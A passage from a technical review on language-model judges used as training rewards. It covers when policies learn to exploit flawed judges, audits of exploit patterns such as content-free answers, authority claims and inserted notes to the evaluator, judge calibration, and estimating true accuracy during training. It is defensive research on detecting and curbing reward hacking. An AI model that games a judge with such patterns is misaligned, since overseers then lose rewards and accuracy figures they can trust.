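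In coding tasks, training settings can change how soon a policy learns to exploit a loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole in the tests. Some policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach onset, the point where half of their responses exploited it. Sampling more responses per prompt and ordering the problems from easy to hard each made onset earlier. Deng and colleagues fitted a small simulator to 10 runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the median onset for the 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11%. They then used the simulator to help choose prompt orders that nearly doubled the time to onset compared with four ordinary orders.

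This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within one run, under the same settings. But an exposure from one recipe is little help in predicting when trouble will start under another.

Deng and colleagues also found that the most common error is not always the one that spreads. In one of their settings, many programs with ordinary mistakes passed the visible tests and few had the expected outputs written directly into the code, but hard-coded outputs eventually dominated. The accepted errors in Zhang's leaky test suite did not spread, which fits the same explanation because they differed from task to task. An auditor should group accepted errors by whether the same habit would work on other prompts.

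The main limits of Lyu and colleagues' study are that it used a single policy of 1.5 billion parameters and that the patterns were planted. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. Without planting, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps. The runs by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues show that policies can find such patterns unaided, but they don't show whether exposure would have predicted which patterns the policies found. A larger policy might also discover patterns outside the 14 families.

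A large policy can still learn to exploit a flawed reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images, using a crude reward that favoured refusing. The share of responses that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% for the smallest model to 18.3% for the largest, but 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before this training.

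### An audit before training

When the reward is a yes-probability, a pattern's average reward r replaces F, and the mean and standard deviation of the rewards replace q and √[q(1 − q)]. This extension follows from how GRPO computes advantages, but Lyu and colleagues tested only hard verdicts. The audit has six steps.

1. Sample the starting policy under its training settings. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses. If a pattern is absent from n responses, its propensity is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so with 256 responses per step its exposure is at most 0.19. A larger batch needs a proportionally larger sample for the same limit.
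2. Score every response with the judge, label the accepted ones and a share of the rejected ones, and sort the accepted errors by kind. Simple rules can pick out the content-free ones. The others need reading, with attention to habits that would work on many prompts.
3. Measure each pattern's propensity and the judge's response to it, using the exact strings that the policy writes. Add known patterns from published tests even if the sample contains none, because a later round of fine-tuning may introduce them. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that trained on another model's solutions, of which 1.2% exploited a loophole, and two of the six began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.
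4. Compute the average acceptance q separately for hard and easy prompts, and rank the patterns by exposure and by expected advantage.
5. For each habit that a correct answer could also have, add it to both correct and wrong responses and compare δ with the judge's d′ on hard prompts. Obtain that d′ from the within-prompt AUC.
6. Repair the judge or filter the responses, then repeat the ranking, because the next pattern on the list may be almost as dangerous.

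An invented audit shows why the fourth step needs more than one column. The judge accepts 30% of all responses, and a training step has 256:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-alarm rate | Exposure | Total advantage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase only | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.46 | +0.67 |
| Claim of authority | 1.5% | 0.60 | 2.30 | +2.51 |
| Repeated verdict | 4.0% | 0.28 | 2.87 | −0.45 |

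The opening phrase fools the judge most easily, and the repeated verdict has the highest exposure, but the claim of authority is most likely to spread first. GRPO would discourage the repeated verdict from the start because the judge accepts it less often than an average response. The judge's weakness to the opening phrase still needs to be fixed, since that phrase could become dominant once the claim of authority is common.

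The simplest fix for content-free answers is a rule that gives them zero reward before the judge sees them. If the judge has a reference answer, leaving the question out of its prompt can also help. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, leaving it out cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of content-free answers from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question.

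Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary judgments plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. Its acceptance of the ten content-free answers fell to 0.1%, and it agreed with human verdicts about as well as a judge trained without the extra examples. They did not test the new judge as a reward in training. In another experiment that *Checking the Checkers* cites, fine-tuning a judge on the strings that fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A fresh search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so the audit after a repair should include a new search as well as the old strings.

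## Calibrating the reward, and what calibration leaves unrepaired

A judge that rejects every empty answer can still score ordinary responses too high or too low. For example, only 60% of the responses it scores at 0.8 may be correct. Calibration corrects such scores with a formula fitted to labelled responses. It takes little compute and doesn't require access to the judge's weights, but it can't make the judge better at ranking responses.

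### Two parameters on the verdict logit

The usual formula is the Platt fit. It multiplies the verdict logit L by a slope a, adds an intercept b, and uses the logistic function σ to turn the result back into a probability:

r = σ(aL + b)

The auditor fits a and b by logistic regression of the labels on the logits, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. For their main judge, Agnihotri and Kapoor obtained a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. A raw yes-probability of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. Calibration changes the logit to 0.88, which gives a reward of 0.71.

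The intercept moves the criterion. With these values, the reward reaches 0.5 at a raw logit of −b/a = 0.54, or a yes-probability of 0.63, so the fit made the judge stricter. The other judge has a = 0.718 and b = −0.799, so its reward reaches 0.5 only at a yes-probability of 0.75.

A slope below 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. As long as the slope a is positive, neither parameter changes the order of responses, so the pooled and within-prompt AUCs stay the same.

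Temperature scaling is a Platt fit with no intercept, so it can't correct leniency. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fitted a temperature for each of three benchmarks using small labelled samples. On new items, the fitted temperatures improved the log-likelihood for one benchmark and worsened it for the other two. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several calibration methods on scores from language-model judges. It found that isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, overfitted when there were few distinct scores, and that the Platt fit was the most robust default.

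The normal model shows what a and b depend on. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a response is correct are the log-odds of the base rate plus the evidence from its logit. If the logits of correct and wrong responses have the same standard deviation SD and their means have the midpoint m, this gives

a = d′ / SD

b = ln[π/(1 − π)] − a·m

The base rate π appears only in the intercept b. If the policy starts getting fewer answers right but the logits of correct and wrong responses are distributed as before, the slope stays valid and b must fall by as much as ln[π/(1 − π)] does.

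### Calibration error, Brier score and AUC

Expected calibration error is computed by sorting responses into bins by score, usually ten. It is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of correct responses, weighted by the number of responses in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each response's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. Lower values are better for both measures.

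Suppose that half of a judge's responses are of a kind that is correct 90% of the time, and the other half of a kind that is correct 10% of the time. Three judges score them:

| Judge | Score for the good kind | Score for the bad kind | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Informative and calibrated | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
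| Informative but lenient | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The judge in the first row, an example from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), is perfectly calibrated because half of the responses it scores at 0.50 are correct. But it can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, so a policy would learn nothing from it. The lenient judge has by far the worst calibration error but would be much more useful. Its logits are 2.2 too high, so a Platt fit with a = 1 and b = −2.2 would turn it into the judge in the second row.

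The Brier score ranks the three judges sensibly because it counts both kinds of failure. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) shows that it is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The calibration loss is the average squared gap between the judge's score and the true share of correct responses at that score. The refinement loss is what remains once that gap is removed. The lenient judge has a calibration loss of 0.08, which a refit removes, and a refinement loss of 0.09. The judge that outputs the base rate has a calibration loss of 0 and a refinement loss of 0.25, so a refit does not improve its Brier score.

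### Two readouts of the same model

Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment is the most direct test so far of a calibrated yes-probability as a training reward. They trained their Qwen3-1.7B policy on 5,584 problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset and changed only the reward between runs. The reward came from the answer key, a coin flip or one of two judges.

Both judges came from the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, and received identical prompts. The softmax judge was the ordinary model, with the yes-probability read from its next-token probabilities. The other was a decision model, trained to return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, built this decision model, so they had an interest in its success. They fitted a and b for each judge on the same 1,024 labelled responses, which four other models had written, and then kept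 the values fixed.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Solved at least once in four attempts | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

The policy trained with the decision model's reward scored 4.65 points higher than the untrained model (95% interval 3.00 to 6.55) and 0.10 points lower than the policy trained with the answer key (1.75 lower to 1.50 higher). Training with a coin-flip reward was a needed control because Qwen models sometimes improve at maths even with random rewards. Here, the gain from the coin flip was within the noise.

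The training code also checked every response against the answer key, so each judge's calibration and discrimination could be measured on the 25,600 responses that its own policy wrote:

| | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
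| Correct response ranked first when only one of eight is correct | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The softmax judge has almost twice the decision model's calibration error, but its AUC is only slightly lower, corresponding to a d′ of 2.24 instead of 2.41. Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average score and accuracy, so at least 0.09 of the softmax judge's 0.141 comes from scoring responses too low overall. A new intercept would remove most of that. The last row is more relevant to GRPO because it compares responses to the same prompt, and there the decision model has a real but moderate advantage.

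It is unclear whether that advantage produced a better policy. The difference of 1.30 points on MATH500 has a 95% interval from −0.50 to +3.10, and each reward had only one training run. Evaluating one checkpoint twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%, so a difference of about one point could come from the evaluation alone. In 57% of the groups, all eight responses were correct or all eight were wrong, which limited how much the better ranking could help.

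The experiment shows that a calibrated judge can train a small policy about as well as an answer key on problems that the policy often solves. It doesn't establish that calibration improved training, because both judges were calibrated and no policy was trained on raw yes-probabilities.

### Hard problems and a new base rate

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained three policies for 50 steps, using only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model's reward brought MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. A third reward, which used the answer key but gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before their first error, reached 75.7%. The differences between the three are within the noise.

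The decision model was overconfident on these problems. It gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct, down from 36% of the maths responses used for the fit. It still distinguished correct from incorrect answers as well as before, with an AUC of 0.89, slightly higher than the 0.877 on the maths responses.

That drop in the base rate is enough to explain the overconfidence. In the normal model, a judge with a d′ of 1.7 that is calibrated where 36% of answers are correct would give an average score of 0.28 where 17% are correct, which matches the observed average. The calibration error of 0.11 equals the gap between 0.28 and 0.17, which happens only if the scores are too high in practically every bin, as a wrong intercept would make them.

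The judge's yes/no verdicts support the same conclusion. It accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.70 and a criterion of +0.46. The criterion that minimizes errors is +0.34 for the data used in the fit, where 36% of answers are correct, and +0.93 for the hard problems, where 17% are. The judge's criterion was therefore roughly right for the fitting data but too lenient for the hard problems. On the full training set, however, the policy was right much more often than 36% of the time, and both judges scored its answers too low.

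Agnihotri and Kapoor propose, but have not yet tried, refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers. By the formula for b, the intercept should fall by 1.01. With 100 independent labels and a known slope, the intercept's standard error would be about a third of a logit, so a correction of this size would be clearly detectable, but the estimate would not be precise.

The refit would make the average score accurate, but it might not speed up learning. In the same normal model, it would reduce the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 0.44 to 0.37. It would also reduce the standard deviation of the wrong answers' rewards from about 0.21 to 0.15, so fewer wrong answers would earn a high reward. The policy would get a smaller but less noisy signal, and only a training run could show which change matters more.

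It's also uncertain how much the overconfidence contributed to the lower accuracy. In this run, the decision model's reward included partial credit for steps as well as the probability of a correct answer. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0.

### What averaging over option orders removes

Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged the yes-probability over both option orders before fitting a and b. Suppose a response's logit is e without a position effect, and the judge favours the option listed first by w logits. The logits in the two orders are then e + w and e − w. If e = 0, the two probabilities average exactly 0.5 whatever w is, so the position effect no longer moves the criterion.

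The averaged score is still less confident than it should be. With e = 2 and w = 1.5, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.62, and their average is 0.80 instead of the 0.88 the judge would give without a position effect. Averaging the logits would recover e exactly. If w is the same for every response, neither kind of average changes the ranking, and a slope above 1 can restore most of the lost confidence. If w varies between responses, averaging can improve the ranking too, which a Platt fit can't do.

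How much averaging helps depends on the judge. Without it, the softmax judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on a set of maths, science and code responses, while the decision model lost at most 0.8 points on any benchmark. When a judge compares two responses, the equivalent is to swap their order. Li and colleagues found that swapping raised the accuracy of Jev, a commercial decision model, by 0.8 points but did not make its errors easier to identify from its confidence.

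Averaging over both orders doubles the number of judge calls and removes only bias that changes sign when the order changes. A preference for the word "correct", a generous prompt and a liking for tidy answers all bias the judge in the same direction in both orders, so their effects remain in e.

### Well-calibrated judges that style can mislead

Several studies from autumn 2026 tested decision models as judges of paired responses. One of them, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), compared 14 decision models with four conventional language-model judges. Jev 1.14 had the lowest calibration error of all the judges, at 0.019, but its accuracy was 12.9 points lower when the worse response was also more elaborate. The other decision models lost 15 to 33 points.

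Subramanian also inserted a note to the evaluator in the worse response. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and none of DReX-Max's, although DReX-Max's calibration error of 0.024 was almost as low as Jev's. A calibration test would therefore have found little difference between the two judges, even though a policy could exploit Jev far more easily.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found an even larger effect of tone. Its maths and science questions each had two correct responses, one clearer than the other. When the clearer response was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Jev's fell from 100% to 27%, although its calibration error on the original pairs was only 0.03. The rewriting may also have made the responses less clear, so tone may not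 explain the whole drop.

Among the eight decision models in that study, those with lower calibration error were not consistently less biased. Even when a model gave a verdict with a probability above 0.9, the emotional tone reversed it about half the time. Other cues, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people prefer one response, left the verdict unchanged but often shifted the probability by more than 0.10, which would change the reward by the same amount.

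Calibration error can be low despite these biases because it averages over all responses with similar scores. In Li and colleagues' results, when Jev's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right on 95% of pairs in which both responses had the same style, but on only 83% of pairs in which the worse response was more elaborate. A single a and b can't correct both groups, because equal logits get the same correction.

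*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses this with multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of several groups, such as long and short responses. On five benchmarks, the method reduced known biases and improved the judge's performance. It resembles giving each group its own intercept in the Platt fit. If the groups depend on the response, this can reorder the responses to a prompt and so remove an offset that favours one style. If they depend only on the prompt, for example on its subject or difficulty, the order within each prompt stays the same. Someone has to name the groups in advance, so a bias that nobody has thought of remains uncorrected.

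### What to refit

Doctors face a similar choice when they use an existing model to predict patients' outcomes at a new hospital. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, describes refitting only the intercept when the outcome is more or less common than in the original data, and both the intercept and the slope when the original model may have overstated the effects of its predictors.

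Refitting only the intercept makes sense when the judge's AUC is about the same as before but its scores are too high, or too low, in nearly every bin. The usual cause is a new base rate, as on the hard problems. As a policy improves from 17% to 36% correct, the intercept should rise again by 1.01. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a fit made on earlier checkpoints goes out of date, and that one fit for all prompts misses differences between kinds of prompt, such as coding and creative writing. The labels should therefore come from the current policy's outputs on the prompts in use.

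Refitting both parameters makes sense when high scores are too high and low scores too low, or the reverse. This can happen when the judge scores a new subject. Agnihotri and Kapoor's maths fit reduced the decision model's calibration error in four other areas, but on code the error fell only from 0.162 to 0.142. Only 74% of the programs the judge scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting both parameters on 100 labelled programs reduced the error to 0.090. The maths fit made the softmax judge worse in all four areas, so a fit from another subject can be worse than no fit.

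An auditor can use a closed testing procedure to decide how many parameters to refit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes the general method, which starts by comparing the unchanged model with the most complex update. For a Platt fit, the auditor first checks whether refitting both parameters raises the log-likelihood of the labels by more than 3.0. If not, the auditor keeps the old values. Otherwise, the auditor refits the intercept alone and keeps that simpler fit unless refitting the slope as well raises the log-likelihood by more than another 1.9. These limits correspond to a 5% significance level.

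When the within-prompt AUC is low, refitting won't help. Li and colleagues had Jev check general responses for false statements without any reference material. It agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, close to chance, with an average confidence of 0.91. Calibration could only have lowered that confidence to about 0.5.

Agnihotri and Kapoor found that a more thorough refit added little. On responses from other models, the decision model had a Brier score of 0.179 with a two-parameter fit, and retraining its whole output layer on 1,600 labels lowered this only to 0.178. The ordinary Qwen3.8-27B with a new output layer scored 0.198. The decision model's advantage therefore came mostly from its internal representation of the responses, and adjusting the final score cannot supply that representation.

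A judge can become more accurate without becoming larger. In Subramanian's tests, giving Jev a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 raised its accuracy on difficult comparisons from 82.3% to 91.4%. Letting the small model Qwen3.5-4B reason before its verdict raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0%, though each judgment then took about two minutes on a laptop.

Replacing one judge with another of similar ability may change much less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that three conventional language-model judges repeated Jev's most confident errors 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Any candidate replacement should therefore be tested on the responses that the current judge gets wrong with high confidence.

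## Telling a rise in reward from a rise in quality during training

An audit done before training goes out of date as the policy changes, and the reward curve alone cannot show whether the responses are improving. An auditor can find out by continuing to label responses during training, and about a hundred labels per checkpoint are enough to explain a large rise in reward.

### Four explanations for one rise in reward

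The earlier equation for average reward under hard verdicts, with R for the acceptance rate and θ in place of π for the base rate, is

R = θH + (1 − θ)F

Suppose that R rises from 0.50 to 0.70 under the neutral judge from the audit example. That judge began with H = 0.757 and F = 0.243, so half the responses were correct at the start. Any of these changes would produce the same reward curve:

| What changed | θ | H | F | d′ | c |
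|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (R = 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.757 | 0.243 | 1.39 | 0 |
| The policy is right more often | 0.89 | 0.757 | 0.243 | 1.39 | 0 |
| A habit moves every response 0.66 SD towards yes | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.39 | −0.66 |
| Only the wrong answers become more convincing | 0.50 | 0.757 | 0.643 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| A habit worth 0.95 SD hides a loss of accuracy | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.39 | −0.95 |

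The true accuracy could be anywhere from 29% to 89%, and other combinations would widen the range further.

With H, F and θ measured at two checkpoints, the rise splits exactly into three parts. Writing Δ for a change and a bar for the average of the two checkpoints,

ΔR = J̄·Δθ + θ̄·ΔH + (1 − θ̄)·ΔF

The first term is the reward that came from better answers. The other two are the reward that came from the judge accepting correct answers and wrong answers more readily. For example, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate on answers from Zhou's policy would have risen by 19.3 points from before training to after. Accepting wrong answers more readily added 19.7 points, while small falls in accuracy and in the hit rate each subtracted about 0.2.

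The same split works for yes-probability rewards, with average scores in place of H and F.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes errors. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that uses the test's known error rates. For a judge, rewriting the equation as R = F + θ(H − F) and solving for θ gives

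θ = (R − F) / (H − F)

The denominator is Youden's J. H and F come from a labelled sample, so their sampling error carries over to θ. For n verdicts, m₁ labelled correct responses and m₀ labelled wrong ones, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance:

Var(θ) = [R(1 − R)/n + θ²H(1 − H)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / J²

Verdicts are easy to collect in large numbers, so the first term can be made tiny. The other two shrink only with more labels, and a small J magnifies all three. With 100 labeled correct responses, 100 labeled incorrect ones, and a true accuracy θ of one half, the standard error of θ is 0.06 for the neutral judge (J = 0.51) and 0.08 for the lenient judge (J = 0.35). For a judge with H = 0.60 and F = 0.50, J is only 0.10 and the standard error rises to 0.35, so a 95% interval would cover every possible accuracy. At J = 0 the judge accepts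 right and wrong answers equally often, so its acceptance rate contains no information about θ.

Fresh labels also measure θ without any judge, because the share of correct responses in a labelled random sample from the current policy is an unbiased estimate. The judge's verdicts on the remaining responses can make this estimate more precise, but the Rogan–Gladen formula is a poor way to use them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare that formula with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which takes the judge's acceptance rate over all responses and subtracts the amount by which its acceptance rate exceeds the share correct in the labelled sample. A variant, PPI++, starts from the share correct in the labelled sample and adds a weighted adjustment based on the verdicts. They prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than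 Rogan–Gladen when the labelled responses are a random sample of the same population, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any regular estimator can be for yes/no verdicts.

Their formulas give these standard errors for θ with 200 random labels, unlimited verdicts and half the responses correct:

| Method | Neutral judge, d′ = 1.39 | Better judge, d′ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.035 | 0.035 |
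| Rogan–Gladen | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| PPI | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| PPI++ | 0.030 | 0.023 |

With the neutral judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than ignoring the judge. Real judges often do no better. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The correction needed fewer labels than direct labelling for the same precision in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none in a similar test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many labels as using no judge. The comparison also undercounts the labels needed to use a judge, because it leaves out those needed to find enough wrong answers.

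### Error rates from an earlier checkpoint

Rogan–Gladen is attractive because its labels might be reusable. H and F do not depend on the share of responses that are correct, so if they stay the same, one labelled set can be used at any later accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the estimate then remains unbiased when θ differs between the labelled and the new responses, while PPI becomes biased.

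During training, though, H and F move. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results from borrowing another model's rates. With an earlier checkpoint as the other model, it is

estimated θ − true θ = [θ(H_new − H_old) + (1 − θ)(F_new − F_old)] / J_old

The numerator is the reward gained from easier acceptance, and dividing by J inflates it. In the worked example, the 0.66 shift towards leniency adds 0.20 to the reward and 0.39 to the estimated accuracy. Applying Qwen3-8B's original error rates to its acceptance rate on the later answers from Zhou's policy gives an estimated accuracy of 75%, when the true accuracy was 20%.

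Fiedler was concerned about labelling one model's answers and reusing the judge's error rates for other models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, showing judges the models' reasoning without the final answer and estimating the error rates only from Qwen's responses. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the error rates from Qwen's responses put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When the error rates were estimated separately for each model, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap.

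Finding no significant difference in J between two models is not enough to justify sharing labels between them. In maths, the two models' J values did not differ significantly and their accuracies were 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Sharing labels between a policy before and after training is at least as risky, because training has selected for responses that this particular judge accepts.

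The remedy is to label both sides of the comparison, preferably on the same prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that detected unsupported claims in six models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on which follow-up prompt the models received. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found a 9.3-point difference between two of those prompts, while the reference rater found a 2.3-point difference. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the true difference is less certain than the disagreement between the scorer and the rater. Likewise, when two checkpoints are compared, the error in the measured improvement is the scoring bias at the later checkpoint minus the bias at the earlier one.

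### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training makes a policy worse while its reward rises. Their checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, never changes, and accepts every correct response, so H = 1. They model training as gradient flow, which increases expected reward smoothly, without sampling noise.

Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Since the checker rejects no correct ones, θ = R(1 − q), and the rate of change of θ is

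dθ/dt = (1 − q)·dR/dt − R·dq/dt

The first term is the correctness gained as acceptance rises, and the second is the correctness lost as accepted errors displace correct responses. Moya and colleagues prove that some later policy in the flow has higher reward but lower correctness than an earlier one if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. For example, when R = 0.70 and q = 0.30, correctness falls if q rises faster than R.

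Their simplest example shows why this can happen even though the reward treats correct responses and accepted errors identically. Suppose that a prompt has one correct response, one accepted error and one that the checker rejects, each with its own logit in the policy. The log-odds of the accepted error against the correct response then change at the rate

(1 − R) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response)

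Between correct responses and errors the judge accepts, whichever the policy already writes more often becomes more common relative to the other. In a real network, responses also share parameters. Accepted errors gain further if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If those changes disfavour accepted errors strongly enough, the share of errors falls.

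As in the collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed, correctness can fall here although J is never negative.

### Why training records are not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training logs can be guaranteed to reveal the errors the judge accepted, even if the logs record every prompt, response, verdict, gradient and weight.

The proof compares an answer key under which every response the checker accepts is correct with one under which some accepted responses are wrong. The checker's verdicts don't depend on which key is true, so two training runs, one under each key, with the same starting weights and random choices will sample the same responses, receive the same rewards and make the same updates. Their records are identical, so a monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them.

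Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help a monitor identify them. For any answer key that marks some accepted responses correct and others wrong, another key swaps those labels and produces the same record. Any guess the monitor makes about an accepted response is therefore right under one key and wrong under the other.

The swap also shows that no change to the update is guaranteed to fix the problem. Any change that makes accepted errors rarer under one key makes correct responses rarer under the other. This is true even of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far the policy moves but not the direction. The same reasoning applies when the reward is a yes-probability, because the judge's logits are also the same under both keys.

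The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible answer key, even one that counts an empty response as solving an equation. Anyone who knows that empty responses are wrong can spot them in the logs. That knowledge comes from outside the record, and it doesn't help when the errors the judge accepts look like real solutions. Agnihotri and Kapoor could follow their judges' accuracy throughout training only because their code also checked responses against the answer key.

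### Putting the labels into the update

Moya and colleagues then use labels on accepted responses to change the training update itself. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, the direction in which ordinary training moves the weights, and let h be the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Subtracting h directly could also suppress correct responses, since both kinds depend on the same weights. The projected audit correction first removes the part of h that lies along g:

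h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

update = g − λh⊥

Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, acceptance keeps rising at its original rate ‖g‖². The probability of an accepted error changes at the rate g·h − λ‖h⊥‖², so it falls if λ‖h⊥‖² exceeds g·h. The probability of a correct response must then rise, because acceptance is still rising and every correct response is accepted.

The auditor estimates h by selecting each accepted response for labelling with a known probability and weighting each error found by the inverse of that probability. The theorem assumes exact gradients and labels that cover every accepted error the policy can produce. Partial labelling can also work, as long as the estimated direction keeps opposing the errors as the policy changes.

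The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B on a small puzzle. The model had to replace six digits according to a table and write the resulting twelve, but the checker looked only at the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one wrong digit before them, so copying the hint earned the reward. Moya and colleagues had fine-tuned the model beforehand on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. These are the results on test prompts after 20 rounds of GRPO, averaged over five runs:

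| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses labelled | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter labelled | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter labelled | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Under GRPO alone, F rose from 0.56 to 0.99 even though the checker did not change. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the starting rates would have given an accuracy of 99% for a policy that was right 2% of the time.

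Labelling a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for all of them. The projection mattered less than the labels. With every accepted response labelled, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the version without it ended about as well.

The puzzle is an easy case because every prompt shares one planted shortcut, and a few labels are enough to find its direction. The experiment also has no run that just gave labelled errors zero reward, so it does not show that changing the gradient works better than correcting the reward.

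The assumption that the checker accepts every correct response fits most language-model judges poorly. If a judge rejects some correct responses, the policy may stop producing them because they earn no reward. Total correctness can then fall even while accepted errors become rarer, so an auditor has to label rejected responses too.

### What to sample and how many labels to buy

Before training, the auditor draws a panel of prompts at random from the training distribution and keeps it out of the training data. At each checkpoint, the current policy answers the same panel and the judge scores the answers, both using their training settings. Using the same prompts removes much of the variation between checkpoints, provided the analysis resamples whole prompts and keeps each prompt's answers from both checkpoints together.

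Responses with unusually high rewards are also worth reading, but in a separate sample, because a sample chosen to find failures can't be used to estimate how common failures are. For one follow-up prompt, Crayton's scorer had a precision of 0.67 in a sample chosen for difficult cases and 0.96 in a balanced one.

The auditor also keeps a few dozen responses from the first checkpoint and has the judge re-score them each time. If their logits change, the cause is a change to the judge, its prompt or its software rather than the policy.

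The number of labels depends on the question. These figures assume one response per prompt, except in the last row, and use the neutral judge:

| Aim, at 95% confidence where an interval is given | Labels at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| θ within ±0.10, when about half are correct | 96 |
| θ within ±0.05, when about half are correct | 384 |
| c within ±0.2 | 94 correct and 94 wrong |
| d′ within ±0.2 | 376 correct and 376 wrong |
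| Detecting a rise of 10 points in F | 292 wrong |
| Within-prompt AUC within about ±0.04 | 100 mixed groups of 8 |

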